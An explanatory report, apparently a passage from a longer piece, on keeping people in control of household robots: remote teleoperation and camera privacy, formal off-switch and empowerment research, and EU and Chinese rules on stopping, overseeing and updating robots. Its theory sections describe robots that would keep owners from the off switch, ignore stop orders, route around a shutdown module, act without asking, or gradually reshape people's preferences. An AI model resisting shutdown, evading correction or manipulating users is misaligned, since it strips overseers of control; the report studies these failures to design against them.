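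The written terms offered little protection at launch. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), last updated the day before, covers the website, orders and marketing but doesn't mention the robot's cameras or remote sessions. Buyers will have to accept separate terms of sale when they pay, which may make some of the promises contractually binding.

People who agree to let a household robot record them may not control who sees the recordings. SMARTmania reports that in 2020, test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner photographed homes to collect training data. The testers had consented to the data collection, but some of the workers hired in Venezuela to label the pictures shared images in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The manufacturer and the labelling company called the sharing a breach of contract.

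BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that defenders of remote operation compare it to letting in a housekeeper or a plumber. The comparison is fair when it comes to trusting a stranger in the house, and some of the survey's participants reasoned the same way. It fails for the recordings, because plumbers don't normally film a customer's home to help their employer train other workers.

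### A cleaning service that keeps a technician connected

Tau Robotics sells cleaning by the hour instead of selling robots. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes its invitation-only pilot, which the company opened to 1,000 households in San Francisco in 2026 at $30 an hour. Its humanoids vacuum, wipe kitchen counters and take out the rubbish. Technicians in virtual-reality goggles supervise them remotely and step in when a robot gets stuck. Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, said that it is mostly humans who direct where a robot vacuums.

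A NEO owner gives an Expert access for particular sessions. Tau's service includes remote supervision, so its customers mainly decide whether to have the robot in their homes at all.

If something goes wrong, the technician can put the robot into a safety mode that makes it lie down on the floor. This is a sensible way to stop a humanoid, because one that lost power while standing could fall on somebody. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that these machines are heavier than they look and may thrash when they try to get up after a fall.

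A remote stop works only if the connection holds and the technician notices the danger through the robot's cameras. A resident standing behind the robot might notice the danger sooner. Residents would need a stop control that works without the technician, but CBS News doesn't describe one.

Tau also uses the robots' video to train its AI. Asked about security, Koch said the company has "full control" over the data it collects. That doesn't address Goldberg's concern that the cameras could record things like receipts and bills lying around in people's homes, though it may reassure customers worried about hackers.

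### The person at the controls and the person at home

Both companies can truthfully say that a human is in control while an operator is driving, and such a robot has little autonomy on the operational axis of Kim and colleagues' taxonomy. But the resident may have no more influence over it than over a robot running the manufacturer's program. An operator who doesn't know about the glue will also pick up the mug by its handle. The nearly equal ratings of those two robots in the survey reflect this lack of influence.

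A remote driver can still increase the resident's control. If she explains about the glue, a person will usually understand at once, whereas some policies in the tests of changed instructions kept reaching for the wrong object. This only works if the operator can hear her and is willing to do as she asks, even when the company would prefer a faster wash or a more useful recording. She also needs a way to end the session if the operator doesn't listen.

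The owner can also be the wrong person to ask for permission, because whoever books an Expert admits a stranger on behalf of everyone in the home, including partners, guests and children. The others may find out only when the lights on the robot's head change colour. Unless 1X gives them controls of their own, their protection depends on the blurring and the owner's choice of forbidden areas.

Both companies expect to need fewer operators. In January 2026, 1X presented a model that generates a short video of how an unfamiliar task should look, then converts it into movements. According to SMARTmania, the model needed 12 seconds of computation for every 5 seconds of movement and had trouble with pouring. Other companies' robots also remain unreliable in unfamiliar homes. In results published in September 2026, humanoids from the company Figure completed 56 per cent of household trials in 30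 such homes, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

Koch estimates that Tau will phase out its technicians around 2028 or 2029. Strangers would then no longer watch the kitchen live, although the cameras could still record it. Only a technician can make the robot lie down, so nobody could do so after the phase-out unless Tau gives residents that control.

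## Two formal arguments for leaving people in control

A stop control is useful only if the robot leaves it in working order. Suppose the washing-up robot tries to score as many points as possible and gets 10 for each clean item. If its owner switches it off halfway through, it scores nothing for the remaining items. A robot that planned well enough could therefore score higher by keeping her away from the switch, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself.

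Most of the robots described so far don't plan like that. They imitate demonstrations or repeat what training rewarded, and even the arm that ignored the instruction "remain still" was probably not trying to avoid being stopped. The arguments below are about robots that choose actions by calculating how much good each will do. Some theorists want such a robot to be uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them decide. Others want to reward it for preserving people's ability to affect the world.

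### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action whose value to her is u. She knows u, and the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot has three options:

- It can act without asking, which is worth u.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
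- It can defer, meaning that it proposes the action and waits. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth u, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A perfectly informed, rational person allows the action when u is positive and switches the robot off when u is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth whichever is larger, u or 0. The robot has to average over the values it considers possible (E stands for this average, weighted by probability):

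value of acting = E[u]

value of switching off = 0

value of deferring = E[max(u, 0)]

max(u, 0) is always at least as large as both u and 0, so its average is never below the value of acting or of switching off. If the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

Suppose a robot is about to soak a mug in hot water. It estimates a 0.8 probability that the mug will come out clean, an outcome worth +10, and a 0.2 probability that the handle will come off, an outcome worth −20. Its owner knows that the handle was glued on, but she may make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a person who makes the wrong choice with a fixed probability.

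| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Defers to an owner who is always right | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |
| Defers to an owner who is wrong 20% of the time | 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.2 × (−20) = 5.6 |
| Defers to an owner who is wrong 40% of the time | 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.4 × (−20) = 3.2 |

An owner who is wrong 40 per cent of the time stops too many good washes and allows too many bad ones, so the robot does better by acting without asking. Asking is better only if the owner is wrong less than one third of the time.

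That point depends heavily on how certain the robot is. If it were 99 per cent sure that the wash would go well, acting would be worth 9.7 and deferring to a perfect owner 9.9. An owner who erred 2 per cent of the time would cancel the difference. If the robot were completely certain, asking a perfect owner would not improve the expected result, and asking a fallible one would make it worse.

The robot must also treat the owner's decision as evidence about u. If people pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about u from being switched off, and it would have no reason to leave the switch working.

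Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes wrong to defer to a person. They say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone, but that this reasoning wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. The distinction matters for assistive robots, whose users may be unable to lift a cup but still know how they want to drink from it.

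Designers can't avoid the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that barely knows what its owner wants can't pick a sensible action to propose, and the loss grows with the number of possible actions.

### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

The proof shows that deferring is best by the robot's own estimate, so it gives no protection if that estimate is badly wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a game in which a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's reward function in one case out of ten. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework in which a robot learns what a person wants while helping them.) For half the possible human preferences, the faulty robot assigns a value of +54 to an action worth −50 to the person. It ignores her order to stop because nothing she could tell it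 would make it rate the action as bad.

This happens in 5 per cent of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5 points. Since the other cases yield 2 points at most, the average is negative whatever she does. Hard-wiring the robot to obey the stop order raises the average to 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid situations in which the switch works. When Carey adds a detour around the switch, the faulty robot takes it.

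Carey therefore argues for a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that still works when the rest of the software is wrong. The law requires emergency stops on many machines, and engineers can check those thoroughly too. It is harder to ensure that a capable robot has no reason to avoid or disable the module, and Carey leaves that unsolved.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of human error can give an AI reason to act without asking. In its example, an AI assistant estimates that booking a certain hotel for its user is worth between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly reliable user is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that the user's answer misrepresents her preference, perhaps because the microphone garbled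 it or she is deceiving herself, the assistant does better to book without asking.

The assistant values information, but that doesn't help either. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it would lose nothing by listening to her answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

One might reply that the assistant is right, because if it has good reason to think she will like the hotel, a "no" probably is a mistake. Neth answers that this is reassuring only if the assistant's initial beliefs are sensible. The off-switch game was attractive because designers apparently didn't have to write down exactly what people want. If they have to give the robot accurate beliefs about what people want, they face much the same problem. This objection seems hard to escape, and it undermines the guarantee, though it doesn't show that robots will usually refuse to defer.

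Designers could respond by making robots more obedient than the calculation supports. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) points out that a robot that follows every order can't do better than the person giving the orders. It still concludes that, since robots' models of people are easily wrong, designers should choose approximations that err on the side of obedience. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the more limited recommendation that engineers avoid learning methods that ignore uncertainty, because when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about their preferences.

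All of this assumes the robot is already trying to do what is best for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such a robot a difficult open problem, and instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that the robot accepts shutdown.

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

In the original game the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

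| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where agreeing is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This policy is worth 1 on average. Running old code without asking and asking only about new code is worth more, (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even with a perfectly rational user and an assistant whose only goal is her benefit, the best policy is to act without asking her half the time.

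The assistant could fix this by telling her which code it has. She could then decide correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. But they also found cases in which limited communication, or giving the person somewhat more information, makes the best assistant defer less often. A moving robot arm can't describe everything its cameras show before each movement, so limited communication is more realistic.

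*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes a robot that waits for the person's decision whatever it knows and however often the person errs. ("Corrigible" means open to correction and shutdown.) The robot has five separate scores: waiting for that decision, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. They are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. In the file example, if the robot told the user nothing about the code, it would still wait, getting an average of 1 when 1.75 was available.

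Nayebi also proves that being open to correction and being beneficial are independent. A robot can accept every correction and still do harm on average, if the person corrects it badly or not at all. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the person switches the robot off whenever the available information favours doing so, but few owners would be that vigilant.

A robot that always waits would also be exhausting to own. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave imagine one that asks whether it should shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. If each question loses some points, the best robot asks only when the answer is worth more than the points lost. With the numbers above, the owner's answer about the mug is worth 4 points when the robot is 80 per cent sure and 0.2 when it is 99 per cent sure. So the robot would ask about a doubtful mug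 and handle the ordinary ones without asking, which is roughly what an owner would want, but it would also handle a glued mug without asking if it had mistaken it for an ordinary one.

Freedman and Gleave found another problem when the game lasts for many rounds. If the person tells the robot to shut down after its first proposal in a 100-round game, the robot has a reason to stay on, because it might propose something better in the remaining 99 rounds. They fix this by adding a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. An order to shut down then implies that no other proposal is worth making. They also note that the disobedient robots in their examples mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person has just rejected.

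The robot may also be able to learn what the person wants without letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that it might then disable the switch, get the information elsewhere and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists this among the conditions on which their result depends. A feeding robot that infers comfort from facial expressions already has another source of this information, and it gains less from leaving the decision to the user as it gets better at reading faces.

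### Measuring a person's options

The off-switch robot has to estimate how much good an action will do. A robot could instead try to increase the person's ability to affect the world, whatever she wants to do with it. The usual measure is *empowerment*, which *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) traces to work by Klyubin and colleagues in 2005. It is the maximum information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world:

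empowerment = maximum of [uncertainty about the later state − uncertainty that remains once the actions are known]

The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions, and the unit is usually the bit. Suppose she is in a hallway with four unlocked doors, each leading to a different room, and picks one at random. An observer who doesn't know her choice has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about which of the four equally likely rooms she will enter. Learning her choice removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If she can reach only one room, her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

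In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states a person can reach. If every door instead led to a random one of the four rooms, she could still end up in any of them. But knowing which door she chose would leave all 2 bits of uncertainty about the room, so her empowerment would be 0. More possible outcomes therefore don't raise empowerment unless she has some control over which one occurs.

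Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), add the person's empowerment to the robot's reward:

robot's reward = ordinary reward + c × person's empowerment

The ordinary reward covers things like avoiding collisions, and c sets how much the person's options count. In the paper's example, a robot operates four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to guess her goal opens B by mistake, while one that maximises her empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because she wouldn't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

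Du and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where heavy blocks trap a person. The robot can move the blocks but doesn't know which square the person is trying to reach. They ran 100 trials for each starting position. The table shows the success rate and the average number of steps in successful trials.

| How the robot decides | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
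| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers it from all the squares | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

If the robot has a short and correct list of possible goals, guessing the person's goal works better than maximising empowerment, because the person reaches it just as reliably and in fewer steps. When the list is wrong or very long, the robot sometimes puts a block on the square the person wants. The person then waits next to the block, which gives the robot no new evidence, so both stay stuck, whereas a robot that maximises empowerment would move the block.

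Du and colleagues also had real people try to land a simulated spacecraft that is hard to control. A learned assistant could adjust their commands, and rewarding it for an approximation of empowerment raised the pilots' success rate. The assistant learned on its own to steady the craft, because a steady craft responds better to its pilot.

Myers and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), argue that this approximation doesn't scale to complicated environments. They instead use *effective empowerment*, which measures how much information a person's actions give about later states, based on how she and the robot actually behave, and so leaves out what she could do but never does. A neural network can learn to estimate it from recorded behaviour. Their method did better than earlier ones in harder versions of the grid and also worked in *Overcooked*, a video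 game where two players cook together.

They also prove that, over a long enough horizon, increasing effective empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum for how well the person does on average. The proof assumes that she can reach every state and that each state is equally likely to be her goal. In a kitchen, for example, she would be as likely to want a smashed mug as a clean one.

Later work has moved from games to language models. Ellis, Myers and Tuyls (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to hand back control when an important decision comes up. Simulated programmers solved almost three times as many hard problems with it as with an assistant trained in the usual way, by imitating examples. These results are encouraging, but they come from software, and a robot in a kitchen can interfere with people in far more ways.

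### What counting options leaves out

People don't always want more options. The man who used the Washington feeding robot at home turned down an extra control, and many people lock medicines or chocolate away from themselves. Du and colleagues describe a corridor blocked by heavy objects, where a robot could either clear a path or carry the person through. They accept that either could be right, depending on the situation. Empowerment favours clearing the path even for someone who is tired and would rather be carried.

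The measure also counts good and bad outcomes equally. It gives the robot a reason not to break the mug, since a broken mug leaves its owner with fewer things she can do, but it gives the same weight to her ability to break the mug as to her ability to wash it. Any preference between the two has to come from the ordinary reward, which somebody still has to specify.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) argues that a robot that increases one person's options can reduce someone else's. Suppose two people share a corridor and the robot has to leave its boxes somewhere. One arrangement gives the first person access to four rooms (2 bits) and the second person access to only one (0 bits). Another gives each person access to two rooms (1 bit each). A robot that serves only the first person will choose the unequal arrangement, and one that maximises the total has no reason to prefer either.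 The household has to decide how to share the options without help from the measure.

Many assistants acting at once can make things worse for everybody, even when each does exactly what its user wants. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine rival booking systems that each make phantom reservations to secure tables for their own users, until fully booked restaurants stand empty.

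Empowerment is also hard to compute. With ten possible movements per step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps, and the robot would have to predict where each one leads. Du and colleagues therefore simulated random sequences and measured how widely the final states were spread. With this shortcut, the person in the grid took 8.79 steps from the corner instead of 5.24, and the robot occasionally still blocked the goal. The shortcut also assumes that chance affects all states about equally and not very much. When that assumption is false, as in the hallway with the random doors, the score would be high even though the person controls nothing.

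Effective empowerment is easier to estimate, but it also has a flaw. If the woman in the hallway always takes the same door, her choice carries no information, so her effective empowerment is 0 even with all four doors unlocked. A robot that relied on this measure could lock the other three doors without reducing her measured empowerment.

### When the robot changes what people want

Robots that infer a person's goals, including those that learn a reward function when someone pushes them, treat those goals as something to discover. Mitelut and colleagues, in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, object that the system can also change those goals. They claim that a very capable AI system could understand people's intentions perfectly, follow them faithfully, seek no power for itself and still leave people with less and less control over the world.

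The argument starts from the observation that people's goals depend partly on their surroundings. A system that recommends actions becomes part of those surroundings and makes some choices more attractive than others. People then make those choices more often, and because the system follows their intentions, it recommends the same choices even more. People still feel that they are choosing freely, because they can't tell from their sense of agency where a wish came from.

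Mitelut and colleagues simulated a person who repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. The value of each action drifts at random. An AI system recommends the best one and raises its value by 1/200 of the size of the random changes. Within 10,000 steps, the person chose one action almost exclusively. The result was similar when the system knew only the person's original values.

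Such a small nudge can matter because it keeps pushing the same way, while random changes partly cancel out. Over 10,000 steps, random changes of size 1 typically add up to about √10,000 = 100. A nudge of 1/200 per step towards the same action adds up to 50.

The simulation therefore makes it plausible that a weak but steady influence can narrow people's choices. It doesn't show that this is guaranteed to happen, because the researchers assumed that recommending an action makes it more valuable. The simulated person also earned much more reward with the system than without it, so the narrowing is a loss only if having options matters for its own sake.

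The best reply, from a reader of their summary, is that agency does matter to people. People typically want to choose among several good options, so a system that had really learned human values would preserve those options. On this view, protecting agency is part of getting a system to understand human values and needs no separate theory. The summary's author responded that agency needs priority over other values, probably outside the ordinary optimisation, because human values are flexible and a system can wear them down.

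The disagreement depends on whether people would still want options after the system had influenced them. If they would, the reply would succeed. But if the system could weaken that wish along with their others, it could keep following their intentions faithfully while they stopped minding the loss of their options.

In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) propose robots that deliberately influence people. Such a robot would estimate a person's trust, comfort and satisfaction and choose actions that improve them, for example by slowing down when trust drops. They warn that a robot able to influence someone for the better can use the same means to manipulate them, but argue that modelling the influence openly at least lets designers build safeguards. In their preliminary study, students followed instructions to drive a four-legged robot either well or badly, and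 observers who didn't know the instructions could largely tell which (a correlation of 0.69). This shows that a robot's movements affect what people think of it, but not that they change what people want.

Neither measure of empowerment would reliably detect such a change. If a robot's influence leaves the woman in the hallway wanting only one of the four rooms, her empowerment is still 2 bits, because the other doors remain unlocked. Her effective empowerment falls to 0, but it would also be 0 if she had always liked that room best.

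## What European law requires of machines that act and learn

While theorists have looked for ways to give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone, European law makes the manufacturer responsible for ensuring that people can switch the robot off. The main text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The EU amended it in 2024 to add procedures for crises and in July 2026 to deal with artificial intelligence.

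The Regulation may not cover every home robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. A robot vacuum cleaner is almost certainly a household appliance, but a humanoid that washes up and folds laundry might not be, and the Regulation doesn't define "household appliance". If the washing-up robot counts as machinery, the following rules apply.

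### Stopping and supervising

Most machines must have an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly and that works in every operating mode. It must end the dangerous movement as fast as possible without creating new risks, so a humanoid might have to lie down, as Tau's robots can, instead of losing power. The Regulation exempts portable hand-held or hand-guided machines, and machines for which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk.

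Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once somebody has given a stop command. If a manufacturer offered a spoken "stop" as a control, an arm would presumably break this rule if it sometimes ignored the command, as the arm in the *DeRail* tests ignored "remain still". A lost connection must also not create a danger, for example by making the machine drop what it is holding. This would matter if a remote session with a robot like NEO broke off.

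*Autonomous mobile machinery* can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, it must have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a person elsewhere. This supervisor can use the function only to start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see its working area, directly or by camera, while doing so. The machine must not run unless the function is active. Under the Regulation, someone who steers a robot remotely is a *driver*, and a remotely driven machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control.

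### Limits on what a robot may learn

Some rules cover machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", another phrase the Regulation leaves undefined. The phrase clearly fits a robot that adjusts its own policy as it works, but it is less clear whether it fits one whose policy changes only when the manufacturer sends a version retrained elsewhere.

A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. If that task is washing dishes in the kitchen, its owner can't have it bathe the dog, even if it could learn to. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times "in order to maintain its inherent safety". That stated purpose limits the requirement to safety, so it doesn't create a general right to correct a robot. It covers correcting a grip that might spill boiling water on someone, but not one that might only break a mug.

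| While the robot is working | When its software or behaviour changes |
|---|---|
| It stops on command | The manufacturer must have assessed the foreseeable dangers of the learning it intends |
| It stays within its task and space | The design blocks dangerous changes to settings or rules, including while the robot is learning |
| It records safety-related decisions, and the data are kept for a year | A log of interventions and new versions of safety software covers five years |
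| Where relevant, it tells operators what it is about to do and why | It can show which safety software is installed, and it collects evidence of changes |

The manufacturer therefore has to block some of the owner's lessons, much as the feeding robot FEAST rejected values outside fixed ranges. The one-year and five-year records serve only to prove compliance when a national authority asks for them. The Regulation gives an owner no access to them, even if she wants to know why her robot changed its grip. The records needn't contain the lessons themselves, which an operator would need to remove one person's teaching by the replay method that Pathak and Krishna tested.

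The rules on ergonomics come closest to protecting people's preferences. Manufacturers must minimise the operator's discomfort and psychological stress, and avoid making the operator work at the machine's pace or do monitoring that requires long concentration. Anyone who operates or adjusts a machine counts as an operator, so a person who finds a feeding robot's approach frightening would have an argument under these rules, though the owner of the glued mug would have a much weaker one.

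### When a software update counts as a new responsibility

Changing a machine can make someone its manufacturer in law, with the duty to assess it and declare that it complies. This happens after a *substantial modification*, which can be purely digital. A change counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It comes after the machine has reached the market or entered service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
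- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- Dealing with that risk requires either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

A manufacturer's planned monthly update doesn't meet the second condition, even if it greatly changes the robot's behaviour. The manufacturer still has its original duties, and must fix, withdraw or recall a robot it has reason to believe doesn't comply.

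| Change | Who has the manufacturer's duties for it |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer sends a planned update | The manufacturer |
| The owner teaches a new grip through the robot's normal teaching function | The manufacturer |
| The owner makes a substantial modification to her own robot for her own use | Not the owner, because the Regulation exempts her |
| A care company makes the same modification to a client's robot | The care company |
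| A shop alters a robot in a way that might affect compliance | The shop, even if the modification isn't substantial |

The exemption for owners gives them some freedom to tinker. It covers a non-professional user who modifies "his or her" own machine, but doesn't clearly protect a friend who makes the modification for someone who can't use their hands.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds a duty of human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up version of the Act. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

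- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is behaving abnormally
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

These powers mostly let people steer a robot while it is operating. Article 14 does not give someone who can override a robot's decision the right to have the robot decide differently in the future.

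Article 14 also no longer applies directly to robots that are high-risk as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. The Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

| Robot | How the oversight duty reaches it | When |
|---|---|---|
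| Machine with high-risk AI in a safety role | Through new requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Assistive robot with high-risk AI that is legally a medical device | Directly | From 2 August 2028 |
| Robot with a high-risk emotion recognition system | Directly, for that system | From 2 December 2027 |
| Robot whose AI is not high-risk | Not at all | – |

AI in a product is high-risk only if the law requires an outside assessment of that product and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. A self-evolving detector that stops a robot arm when people are near could qualify. Software that only chooses how to hold a mug probably wouldn't, although the definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people.

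Some care robots could come under Article 14 as emotion recognition systems. CRAFTT, a feeding system that infers how comfortable a person is, might be one of them if comfort counts as an emotion. A home robot that is exempt from the Machinery Regulation as a household appliance could also come directly under Article 14, because radio equipment is still on the list of products to which the whole high-risk regime applies.

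Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the move leaves machinery in a two-year limbo. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and doesn't brake, with no record to show why. The concern is reasonable, since the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on, for example, data governance and bias. But the same amendment postponed the high-risk rules for other products to August 2028 as well, so machinery isn't waiting longer than they are. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will itself require records of safety decisions for some learning machines. The greater uncertainty is how closely the new requirements will follow Article 14.

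### A home robot that learns and updates

Suppose the owner of the glued mug buys her washing-up robot in September 2028, when both sets of rules should apply. The robot counts as machinery, and its high-risk AI includes a learned detector that keeps the arm away from people. The robot learns from her corrections and gets an update every month.

When the arm swings towards her hand in October, the law protects her well by requiring an emergency stop, limits on the robot's movement and a record of the detector's decisions. In November she teaches the robot to hold the mug by its body. The robot could ignore her teaching without breaching either law, provided that nobody was in danger.

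The December update brings back the old grip. She can stop the robot whenever it reaches for the handle, but neither law requires the manufacturer to restore what she taught it or offer the previous version. If the January update makes the arm faster, the manufacturer must ensure that the new speed is safe, but doesn't have to ask whether she wants it.

How oversight will work in a home is also uncertain. Article 14 requires providers to equip the people a deployer assigns to oversight, but the AI Act doesn't count someone who uses a system privately as a deployer. The Commission will have to decide what an untrained owner, who may be asleep while the robot works, should be able to understand and override.

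### A right to adjust robots and refuse updates

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, gives owners some say over updates. Connected products that install security updates automatically must let users opt out, and manufacturers must provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. The Act's main duties apply from December 2027. But opting out doesn't guarantee that a robot will keep all its functions, and the Act doesn't protect what an owner has taught the robot.

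The argument for a stronger right is that a single update can undo months of teaching. Someone who depends on a feeding robot may have spent weeks finding a speed and distance that work, and can't simply eat without the robot if an update ruins those settings. Updates can also make behaviour worse, as some did in Solomon and colleagues' experiment.

Participants in the same experiment often failed to recognise harmful updates, which is an argument against leaving the decision to owners. An owner who refuses an update may also keep a known fault that endangers visitors or children, who had no say in the choice. Manufacturers would also have to support many versions. If owners could accept or refuse each of 12 monthly updates separately, there could be 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, compared with 13 if they could only stay on one version or move to a later one.

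A compromise would make safety updates compulsory and let owners refuse the rest. This works for an update to a settings menu, but is harder when one neural network controls the whole robot, because retraining the network to fold towels may also change how the robot moves near people. A right to return to the previous version, unless that version has a known safety fault, seems easier to justify. Owners could try an update before judging it, and manufacturers would have to keep only one older version working.

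A right to adjust a robot's behaviour would need limits, and the Machinery Regulation already has suitable ones, since it forbids only changes that could be dangerous. Lawmakers could require manufacturers to offer safe adjustments and preserve them through updates. They would still have to decide which adjustments to require, because a manufacturer can't provide a setting for every preference. The strongest candidates are those that affect a person's body, such as how fast a robot moves a fork towards someone's mouth.

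### China's plan for an emotional off switch

China's industry ministry is consulting from 3 to 9 December 2026 on a plan to write a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, for the state news agency Xinhua, that robots would need a one-click way to turn off their emotional mode. This would give people control over behaviour that needn't be physically dangerous. Robots would also have to keep reminding people that they are dealing with a robot, avoid encouraging emotional dependence and get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact.

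This is a proposal to start work on a standard that doesn't exist yet. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that the drafting period is 18 months and that manufacturers including UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are taking part. Even if the ministry approved the plan immediately, the standard might not be ready until the middle of 2028.

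The EU already requires some of the disclosure in China's plan. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the AI Act has required since 2 August 2026 that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system and when emotion recognition is used on them. But neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation requires a switch for a robot's emotional features, so here China's plan would give users more power to shape a robot's behaviour.

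How much power the switch gives depends on details the ministry has yet to settle. It might turn off only affectionate conversation, or it might also stop a robot from slowing down when someone looks frightened. If wiping a person's mouth counts as intimate contact, a feeding robot might have to ask for confirmation many times during a meal. A single switch would also give the owner of a companion robot only two choices, on or off, even if she liked its jokes and only wanted it to stop saying it had missed her.
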